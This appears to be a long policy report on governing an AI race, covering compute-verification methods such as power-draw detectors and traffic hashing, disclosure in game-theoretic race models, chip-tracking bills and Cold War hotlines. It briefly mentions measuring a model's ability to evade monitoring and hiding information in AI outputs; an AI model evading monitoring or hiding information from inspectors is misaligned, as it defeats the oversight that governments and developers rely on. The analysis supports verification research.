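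Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also worry about gaming. They point out that someone could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity is hard to compare across labs and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing and could be one part of a good system.

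Developers can also reach a limit quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, OpenAI would have taken over two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the current level. At the new rate, it would take less than four months, leaving governments very little time to agree on the next limit.

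Kaplan would add three measures: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This would make gaming harder, and the case for it is strong. It would also add thresholds, and a company that fails one will have a reason to argue that that measure is flawed.

### Regulatory capture and public opinion

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term refers to an industry shaping its regulation for its own benefit, for instance by imposing costs that small competitors can't afford. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

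Sacks's concern is reasonable because Anthropic already hosts embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost its rivals more. However, a waiting period before using a much stronger model would mainly slow the leading labs, including Anthropic. His concern is a good reason to keep companies from setting the thresholds and to exempt small developers, but it doesn't show that the thresholds are wrong. Leaving the matter to the market would also let companies decide how much risk everyone else bears.

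Surveys are one way to find out what the public thinks. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. Requiring public buy-in would give the public a veto over lifting the ban. In the institute's own polling, 64 percent of Americans agreed with this position and 5 percent supported the status quo. IFP cites a Gallup poll in which a large majority of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, but it treats this opposition mainly as a threat to the American lead.

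Chinese respondents seem more enthusiastic about AI than American ones. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The Chinese sample was online and probably more urban and educated than the country as a whole. The question was about everyday products, and someone who likes a translation app may still reject a 1 percent risk of extinction. None of these polls measured how much risk people would accept in exchange for faster growth or a lead over a rival, so the polls are weak evidence for any particular threshold.

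### Countries outside the race

Most of the world's people live outside the United States and China, but a disaster would reach them too. The model of Roussel and colleagues can be extended to include a country that cannot win. If two equal states compete in a winner-takes-all race with a 15 percent risk of disaster, and a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster -1, each racer expects a payoff of 0.28. The bystander gains nothing from a safe win but bears the same risk, so it expects -0.15. Both competitors can therefore consider a race worth running even though it can only harm everyone else.

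IFP wants some of these countries, those with national AI institutes, to work together on risk guidelines and ways to check compliance. The existing international network has ten members, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union, and IFP suggests that it also cooperate with China. Broader international groups would later encourage other countries to adopt the practices that the first group had already settled. This arrangement prioritizes technical knowledge, but it gives most governments no say in how much risk is acceptable.

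A few countries have more practical power because they host large amounts of the compute that American and Chinese developers use. The White House has asserted, for example, that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. A host government could demand inspections or safety standards in return for electricity and permits. Countries without large data centers have no such bargaining power, however much they stand to lose.

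## Does research on verifying AI agreements pay off in every kind of race?

A limit on AI development is worth little to a country that can't tell whether its rivals are following it. Research on how to verify compliance doesn't commit anyone to a limit, so governments can fund it now and decide later whether they want an agreement. The money would be wasted if nobody ever wanted an agreement, or if the methods didn't work.

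### What inspectors would need to know

Inspectors would have to find the AI chips that already exist, keep track of new ones, and make sure that nobody uses declared chips for forbidden work. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into these three tasks. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the main type of AI chip.)

Governments also need time to respond to a breach. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause during which both countries keep adding computing power. A trailing country that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it starts a year later, it needs only 8.6 months, because it has more chips by then. Inspectors who took ten months to notice the cheating would be soon enough in the first case but too late in the second.

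Chip accounting covers the first two tasks. New chips are relatively easy to count because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Registries and location checks can then track the chips to declared data centers. Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research group cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner but matched only 15 percent of them to specific buildings. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and used public information, so intelligence agencies could probably do better.

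### Measuring electricity

Training a model and running a finished one draw electricity in different patterns, so a meter outside the chip can give clues about what it is doing. Total power use is a weak guide to the amount of computing, because some calculations take far more energy than others. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, find that power readings alone set only a loose limit on hidden work. The limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can also re-run the declared work and make other checks.

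A more promising approach is to compare the current a chip draws with recordings of permitted work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this in November on an H200, an Nvidia data-center chip. A probe clamped to the chip's power supply recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a detector to recordings of the chip idling, reading prompts and generating text, with no examples of training. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways.

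Kimpson also ran the detector continuously on recordings from a separate day. It caught all 188 of the hidden training episodes in the analysis, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These results are impressive for a method that needs no examples of cheating. But Kimpson tested only one chip and one model, which had 168 million parameters and was tiny by current standards. At the same false-alarm rate, 100,000 chips with one probe each would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. An alarm also means only that the chip is doing something undeclared, which could be an honest mistake. Kimpson's disguises didn't adapt to the detector, and in earlier studies of other detectors, deliberate evasion sometimes lowered accuracy considerably.

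### Recording network traffic and re-running work

In June 2026 Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, proposed recording everything that enters or leaves a data center. The system would work as follows:

1. Devices on the data center's outside connections turn the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but doesn't reveal the data.
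2. The inspectors receive the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
3. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility checks the data against the hashes and re-runs the work to see whether it gives the declared results. The inspectors never see the data itself.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Simple optical splitters let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, and both sides contribute to the random numbers that the system needs.

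So far this is a design with feasibility estimates, and nobody has built the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their design assumes that no other connection leads out of the building. They think the largest remaining gap is that information could be hidden in the AI's outputs.

Re-running a small sample can be effective. If a share p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one of them with probability 1 - (1 - p)^k. With 3,200 checks, that probability is 96 percent if one record in a thousand is false and 27 percent if one in ten thousand is, regardless of the data center's size. The re-run must also match the original closely, which is difficult because the same model can produce small numerical differences under different conditions.

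### AI inspectors

A trusted AI could inspect secret material directly. Fist and colleagues describe a system that would examine a rival's records, report only whether the rival had kept the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. For this kind of use, *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) requires that both sides agree on what information can go in and out, that the model keep no memory of the data, and that it be capable and trustworthy. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running such models inside secure hardware that produces tamper-resistant evidence of what they computed.

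Secure hardware can show which model ran, but not that it judged correctly. The country under inspection would have a strong incentive to prepare material that misleads the model. Fist and colleagues expect a constant contest between inspectors and cheats, and would use AI inspectors only alongside other methods.

### How soon the methods could be ready

In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues estimated in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could verify rules for AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. The estimate allows for difficulties such as developers splitting training among many small data centers. One of their schemes needs purpose-built devices in each data center, plus a separate data center that both sides have checked and can use to examine secret material. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules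 for AI in weapons.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. One of these is a meter on the chip that counts its calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms and another 4 years to get them into enough chips.

The two timetables differ partly because Harack and colleagues rely more on equipment that operators can add to existing data centers. This equipment is the more promising option for an agreement in the next few years, but it can monitor only data centers that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden data centers is the first task to become unmanageable as dangerous AI needs less computing power, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings.

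The "serious effort" in the Oxford estimate had only just begun by August 2026, when Fist and colleagues estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical verification, even by optimistic measures. They propose an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and industry, that would give out grants, provide hardware for experiments and coordinate a pilot data center whose work outsiders could check. It would also run a contest in which teams with small computing clusters make mock agreements. Teams could win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated.

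This contest may be the most valuable part of the plan because it would produce evidence about determined cheats, which existing tests mostly lack. The main weakness is that China might not trust methods developed under American leadership. Fist and colleagues acknowledge this but think starting quickly matters more than international participation.

### What verification changes in each strategic world

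Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of verification could block a pause even if both states would benefit from one. Their model doesn't include inspections, but its payoffs show when evidence about a rival would change a state's choice. The examples below use a winner-takes-all race with technological uncertainty of 0.1, as before.

Even imperfect verification can be decisive in Trust, where each state pauses only if it expects the other to. Suppose the states are equal and a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good. A state should then pause only if it is at least 79 percent sure that its rival will. Suppose it starts out 60 percent sure and carries out an inspection that detects a racing rival 70 percent of the time and never falsely flags a pausing one. If the inspection finds nothing, the state's confidence rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), or 83 percent, so it pauses.

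In Safe Harmony, both states pause whatever the other does, so inspections don't affect their choices. They are still a cheap safeguard, because a new government might worry less about disaster than the last. That could move the two states from Safe Harmony into Trust, and inspectors would need working methods immediately.

In Subversion, proof that the leader has paused doesn't stop the trailing state from racing. The leader also gains little from proof that its rival is racing, since it would rather pause anyway. This could change if the leader shared the benefits of winning. With a lead of 0.2 and a disaster twice as bad as a safe win is good, the trailing state would prefer a joint pause if it could count on receiving at least 34 percent of the value of a safe victory. (The model leaves out what the leader would give up by sharing.) Inspections would then be useful to the trailing state,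 which would want proof that the leader was also keeping to the agreement.

If states choose only once, verification seems useless in Preemption because both race whatever they learn about each other. Gan also starts from a prisoner's dilemma, but adds inspections and lets a country that catches its rival cheating restart its own development. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from a joint pause and 1 from a mutual race, while a country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If inspectors have a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, so neither country gains by it.

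The inspections must also cost less than the countries gain by cooperating, and they become more expensive as the time to respond shrinks. In the example, a pause remains possible until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out a pause from the start. Research that makes monitoring cheaper can therefore help even in a prisoner's dilemma.

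This result is hopeful but fragile, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and both sides racing is still an equilibrium even with inspections. A pause is also harder to sustain when the rivals are more alike, because a rival that cheats can catch up or pull ahead sooner.

An agreement that is good enough for officials who compare average payoffs can still be unacceptable to those who set a strict limit on the risk of betrayal. At the 32 percent detection rate, 68 percent of attempts to cheat would succeed. A government that wanted to cut this to 5 percent would need almost eight times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. In Gan's example, that would cost each country about four and a half times what it gains from cooperation.

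If both sides prefer racing to a joint slowdown, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's low-hazard region, there is no agreement to verify. Some of the research might still be useful. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes methods that could help enforce export controls now and monitor an international agreement later.

### What the research is worth

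Suppose an AI agreement would be worth 100 units, there is a 20 percent chance that governments will seek one, and working verification methods would raise their chance of success by 25 percentage points. The research then has an option value, the value of being able to choose an agreement later, of up to 0.20 × 0.25 × 100, or 5 units.

The 20 percent already allows for the possibility that the world is in the wrong kind of race. A government could think it four times as likely that nobody will want an agreement and still find the research worthwhile. Other assumptions can reduce the value, however:

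| Assumption | Calculation | Maximum worthwhile cost |
|---|---|---|
| The methods work and are ready in time | 0.20 × 0.25 × 100 | 5 |
| They have only a 50 percent chance of being ready in time | 0.50 × 5 | 2.5 |
| One in ten of the extra agreements fails because of hidden cheating, with a loss of 300 | 0.05 × (0.9 × 100 - 0.1 × 300) | 3 |
| One in four fails in this way | 0.05 × (0.75 × 100 - 0.25 × 300) | 0 |

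If an agreement were worth $10 billion, the original 5 units would be $500 million. Fist and colleagues think an ideal computing cluster for developing verification methods might cost tens of millions of dollars. Even if there were only a 2 percent chance that governments would seek an agreement, the research would be worth $50 million. Equipping data centers would cost much more, but governments would have to pay for that only if they made an agreement.

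The most a government should spend on the research depends on its decision rule. If no one seeks an agreement, a government that funded the research has a regret equal to its cost, c. If governments do seek one, a government that skipped the research has a regret equal to the expected net gain it missed, 25 - c. Under minimax regret, a government would therefore fund the research at any cost below 12.5 units. Under maximin, it might reject the research at any cost, because the worst case may be a race in which nobody wants an agreement and the money is wasted.

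### Nuclear test detection

Research on detecting nuclear tests began before the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and what countries could verify affected which tests they banned. The United States started Project Vela, a program for detecting nuclear explosions, in 1959. Vela paid for a worldwide network of about 120 standard earthquake sensors and launched its first satellites within days of the treaty taking effect. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections to distinguish small ones from earthquakes.

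The Group of Scientific Experts, which began work in Geneva in 1976, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. They planned a global system for exchanging earthquake data and ran large trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Countries negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in the mid-1990s could build on this work. Yet two decades of successful preparation were not enough to get every government to join the treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force.

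In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, in Nevada and Kazakhstan. Two treaties from the 1970s limiting the size of underground explosions were still unratified, partly because of disputes over verification. After the experiment, the two countries agreed on new inspection rules, and both treaties took effect in 1990. Better political relations also helped.

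Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, cite Project Vela as a precedent for a US defense research program on AI verification. It is a good precedent for starting early, but nuclear tests are easier to monitor from abroad. An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth that other countries can record without permission. Much less can be detected from outside a data center, so AI verification needs more cooperation, and the Joint Verification Experiment is a more useful model. American and Chinese engineers could test monitoring equipment on a small cluster in each country before either government had to accept a limit.

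### False assurance

Bad verification could be worse than none, because a state that wrongly trusts its rival may pause alone. In one of Kimpson's tests, an incomplete set of reference recordings made the detector miss all 188 hidden training episodes, and it raised no false alarms on permitted work. Testing the detector on known training exposed the fault, because it flagged only 0.17 percent of that training instead of 100 percent. But Kimpson found other faults that such a test would miss.

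Physical inspections can also fail. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment that accuses three men of showing inspectors fake servers in place of equipment they had smuggled to China.

Using several independent methods would make such failures less likely, and publishing an estimate of each method's error rate would help governments decide how much to rely on it. In the table above, the research loses all its value when serious cheating goes undetected in a quarter of the extra agreements. Funders should therefore pay people to try to break the methods as well as to invent them.

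### Exposing secrets

Governments might reject inspections that could reveal military work or a company's most valuable models. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political problem for some agreements. Gan's calculation includes only the resources spent on monitoring, so it could make a pause look easier than it is.

Sending inspectors hashes instead of data should reduce the problem. But the secure facility would still hold extremely sensitive material while checking it, so both sides would need to be confident that nothing could leak. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report by Harack and colleagues, doubts that industry will reach the level of protection states demand in arms control. This is a strong argument for public funding, since companies have little commercial reason to build equipment that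 rival governments would trust.

### Waiting for better methods

Officials could also use unfinished research as an excuse to postpone an agreement. If the race moves faster than the research, verification methods may not be ready in time to be useful.

Governments could use simpler but more restrictive methods, such as stationing inspectors in data centers or switching off the chips and checking that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort for facilities that inspectors know about. Fist and colleagues warn that without better technology, "pacing" could become "a euphemism for pausing," because inspectors couldn't tell dangerous work from harmless work. Research therefore makes a narrower agreement possible, but governments that want a pause don't have to wait for the research.

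### Surveillance

Tools for checking a rival could also help a government watch or control its own people. One mechanism Ansari reviews is a chip that runs only while it has a valid license. A government that controlled the licenses could use them to stop dangerous training, but also to cut off a company it disliked.

The traffic-recording design carries a different danger, which is that police or intelligence agencies might demand access to customers' conversations with AI systems. Inspectors would see only hashes, but operators would have to keep the original data, including those conversations, for as long as the agreement required. An agreement could forbid other uses of the data and require operators to delete it after a set period. A shorter period would protect customers better but leave inspectors less time to find a breach.

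## Does openness about computing power reduce the danger or add to it?

Rivals can tell each other about their computing power without agreeing to limit it. If governments race because they imagine the worst about each other, this kind of openness should calm them. But a government that learns the truth may also find that a rival is just behind it, and speed up. The effect depends partly on what the rivals disclose:

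- The amount of compute is the number of chips a country or company has, and perhaps where they are.
- The use of compute is what those chips are doing, such as training a large model or running a finished one for customers.
- Capability is what the resulting models can do, including models that a company hasn't released.

Knowing how many chips a developer has doesn't tell us how many it uses to answer customers' questions and how many to train its next model. It also doesn't tell us how capable that model will be, because better training methods can produce a stronger model on the same hardware.

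### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compare three levels of knowledge in their model, which gives each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
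|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Developers already know their own capabilities, so a disclosure policy can only move a race from private capabilities (the fourth column) to public ones (the fifth). That makes disaster more likely in two rows and less likely in one. When capabilities are private, only weak teams cut corners, so the winner will have cut corners only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are strong. As µ rises, races between two weak teams become rare faster than close races do, and openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy.

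In this model the team with the highest capability minus safety always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its "decisiveness" parameter, m, measures how reliably a lead turns into victory. The winner is random when m is 0, and the model behaves like the first one when m is very high. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, cutting corners gains so little that two states in a close race soon stop doing it.

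Decisiveness, m, is the inverse of the technological uncertainty, σ, in the model of Roussel and colleagues. Most of the earlier examples use a σ of 0.1, which corresponds to an m of 10, where openness adds to the danger. If σ is 0.2, m is 5 and openness reduces the danger. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways. Nobody knows whether the right σ for AI is closer to 0.1 or 0.2, so these results can't support a general rule for or against disclosure.

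The answer may also change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take and was spending heavily to get one. If AI follows this pattern, openness about capability will become more dangerous as the race goes on.

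The other historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use are less convincing. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. When Washington learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The paper treats this as a race that secrecy made worse. But even after learning that it was ahead, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The paper's example of dangerous openness is Sputnik, which the Soviet Union launched publicly in October 1957. The United States revived its own delayed satellite program and reached orbit four months later. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because there is only one for each combination of secrecy and distance between the rivals.

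### When secrecy makes a slowdown harder

Information has a different role when rivals can respond to it. Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing also considers the case where firms see each other's AI systems only at deployment, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead during the lag, and keeps it even if its rival then starts racing too. A longer lag makes secretly speeding up more tempting.

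The lag matters only at intermediate levels of risk. If the hazard is low, the firms won't pace even with very short lags, and if it is high enough, they can pace however long the lag is. In between, there is a longest lag that pacing can survive. With the profit rates and safety speed used earlier (α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5), a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the safety threshold, their formula gives the following limits:

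| Hazard | Longest lag that pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |

One unit of time here is the time a joint race would take to multiply both firms' profits by about 2.7. Pacing remains possible under more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models. But racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so openness can make a slowdown possible but doesn't guarantee one. The model assumes that a hidden system creates no danger until its developer deploys it. If unreleased systems can cause a disaster, the case for seeing them early is stronger.

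Faster information can also backfire. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that can each stop once and for all, and that learn of a rival's stop after a random delay. Each firm fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. In one of their examples, a firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The result depends on the average delay:

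- If the delay is longer than about 2.3 units of time, both firms may stop at once, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would take too long. They may also race forever.
- If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each firm would rather wait for proof. Neither goes first, and both race forever.
- If the delay is shorter than about 0.6 units, a firm can afford to stop first because a willing rival will soon follow. Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

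A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy a fragile agreement that a large improvement would secure. In this example, no amount of monitoring would secure the agreement if the chance that the rival is willing to stop were below about 5 percent.

### Why the models disagree

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a safety level only once. They can use what they learn about a rival to decide how much safety to sacrifice, but they can't reward restraint or punish cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other, and the prospect of a response restrains them.

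The models also differ in what competitors learn about each other. In the first, teams learn how strong each rival is, and so their own rank. In the pacing model, firms that start level learn whether a rival has sped up, and in *Racing to Ruin* they learn whether it has stopped. Teams in a close race can become more reckless when they know their rank, but information about rivals' conduct can support a bargain.

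A disaster harms every competitor in all these models, but the models differ in how a disaster compares with losing. In the older model, a team with enmity at 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the pacing model, a firm that falls behind still earns something, while a disaster ends all its profits. Openness is more useful to competitors who still have something to protect after losing.

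### What current measures disclose, and to whom

Most practical measures inform a government about chips or customers within its reach and were not designed to reassure a rival. Avellar and Grunewald classify checks on exported chips by whether they establish where the chips are, who controls them or how they are being used.

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it should be. In 2025, CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposed that the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, similarly calls for a single body to know where each chip is meant to be, even after it changes hands. Both are still proposals.

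Location verification would test whether the registry is right. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that this method reveals neither the chip's exact position nor its data. A slow reply proves little, because ordinary network delay, rather than distance, may be the cause.

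Estimates of the cost vary. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial." CSET's preferred system also includes physical inspections to follow up leads, which probably explains some of the difference. CSET expects such a system to help catch smugglers but warns that the shortcomings have received too little attention.

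The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for advanced American chips sent abroad. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A House committee passed a revised version in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement and lets it choose among methods such as location signals and inspections. In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defense act, whose final text was due in December.

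The chip industry's trade association calls the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) points out that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, which would give smugglers time to move chips if they could predict the dates. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and Commerce could meet it by requiring surprise visits. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, notes that the bill explicitly doesn't require kill switches. The bill therefore wouldn't oblige chipmakers to build in a way to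 enforce a pause remotely.

Reports of large training runs show more directly how computing power is used. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, including risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training above a set size, and also covered computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 calculations a second. At full speed, a cluster that size would reach the European threshold in about 28 hours. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari finds that the European and American rules both relied on developers' own figures, with no independent way to check them. Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. If the compute used for leading models doubles every six months, as Ansari reports, raising the European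 threshold tenfold would offset only about 20 months of growth.

Customer checks would require cloud companies to find out who is renting large amounts of compute and why. The revoked US order included such checks for foreign customers. Cloud companies already keep much of the information they would need for billing, and one proposal that Ansari reviews would have them add up each customer's chip-hours without looking at its data or code. A customer could evade this by splitting its work among several providers, so the providers would need to share records. The checks also miss developers that own their data centers, as the largest ones often do.

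None of these measures gives China information about American training runs, or the United States information about Chinese-made chips in Chinese data centers. They could still support a later exchange between the two, because a government can't credibly declare what its companies are doing if it doesn't know.

### Openness in the four strategic worlds

Suppose that rival governments did exchange this information. The likely effects depend on which of the worlds of Roussel and colleagues they are in:

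| What a rival learns | Safe Harmony | Trust | Subversion | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of compute | Little effect | Mixed, since ordinary growth can look like racing | May confirm to the laggard that only racing gives it a chance | May reveal a close race |
| Use of compute | Cheap safeguard | Most helpful | Little effect | Little effect unless the states can respond to each other |
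| Capability | Little effect | Exposes a hidden lead, but also reveals rank | Shows the laggard what is possible | Most dangerous if the states are close |

It is hard to predict how a laggard will react to learning its position. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger arises when the laggard learns that it is close to the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which presents a related model of races between states, finds that a laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if the rivalry is only moderate or the laggard is not very capable. A capable and very hostile laggard is more worrying because it may use the technology while still behind.

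Roussel and colleagues' formulas can give the opposite result. In a winner-takes-all race with σ = 0.1, where a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good, two states that believe they are level are in Trust, where a joint pause is possible. If disclosure then shows that one of them is behind by 0.1, they move to Preemption, where both race. The laggard would win only 27 percent of the time under a joint pause, so it prefers to race, and the leader races in response. Learning that the gap is small can start a race in this model, although it can end one in the older model. A distant laggard can't win in the older model, but here luck always gives it a chance, and cutting corners improves that chance.

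A register of data center addresses would also help a state choose targets for an attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state may attack a rival to stop a technology that would shift the balance of power. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals to use this vulnerability as a deterrent, in which each side would hold back because the other could sabotage or destroy its data centers. This might be stable between two states that could both survive a first strike, but it would be dangerous if either thought it could disable the other at once. Large data centers are hard to hide from satellites, so a list would add most to the danger if it gave the locations of smaller sites or showed which sites were running the most important work. Governments could exchange national totals and leave the addresses with a trusted third party. CSET recommends a certified third party to run its location system, though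 one certified by the US government would not satisfy the Chinese government.

The case for disclosing how computing power is used depends least on the kind of race, provided that the disclosure is narrow. Each side could confirm whether anyone under its control was running a training job above an agreed size, without revealing test scores, methods or locations. In Trust, this is the fact a hesitant government most needs. In the other three worlds it would seldom change a decision, but disclosing it would reveal little about who is ahead and give an attacker little help in choosing targets. Confirmation would have to be quick, since a delay could leave each side waiting for the other to stop first. It would also have to be verifiable, and the tools for verifying it are still at an early stage.

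## How well did Cold War confidence-building measures survive changes in relations?

Confidence-building measures are steps such as hotlines, notifications and inspections that lower the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its forces. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted several between 1963 and 1992. Since 1963, relations between Washington and Moscow have swung from détente to hostility, to cooperation after 1991 and back to hostility over Ukraine, so the history of these measures is a rough test of how well one kind of policy holds up when conditions change.

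### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev wrote to each other through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. At one point Kennedy and his advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and could only guess what Moscow wanted. Miller (2020) describes in *Nuclear Hotlines* how the United States proposed a direct link in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the two governments signed an agreement in June. The link, a pair of teletype machines, opened in August. Planners preferred typed messages because they feared that leaders on a telephone might lose their tempers or be mistranslated.

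Washington and Moscow used the hotline in 11 known episodes during the Cold War. Only the messages from the Six-Day War of June 1967 are readily available to scholars. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) examines each of them. Neither President Lyndon Johnson nor Premier Alexei Kosygin used the hotline in the three weeks before the war, when Egypt expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran. Once the fighting began, they exchanged 19 messages in six days.

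The most useful exchange came on June 8, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty. Johnson told Kosygin what had happened and why American aircraft were heading to the scene, and Kosygin passed the information on to Egypt. Two days later Kosygin used the same link to threaten that the Soviet Union would take all necessary actions, "including military," if Israel didn't stop fighting. Johnson moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, but his replies contained no threats. The fighting soon stopped, though by then Israel had captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop anyway.

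Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, partly because it is faster than the rest of diplomacy. On June 10, a Soviet intelligence officer was supposed to find out over lunch how the Americans would react if the Soviet Union intervened, but the lunch happened too late to affect Moscow's decisions. Their conclusion seems right about bargaining, but the Liberty exchange suggests that the hotline works well for the simpler task of explaining an alarming event.

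In 1971 Henry Kissinger used the hotline to press Moscow over a war between India and Pakistan. The State Department's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* records that the two governments used it again during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. However, Leonid Brezhnev sent his most dangerous message that October, a warning that Soviet forces might act alone in Egypt, through his ambassador. The United States responded by raising the alert level of its forces worldwide. Jimmy Carter said he used the hotline to send the toughest message of his presidency after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

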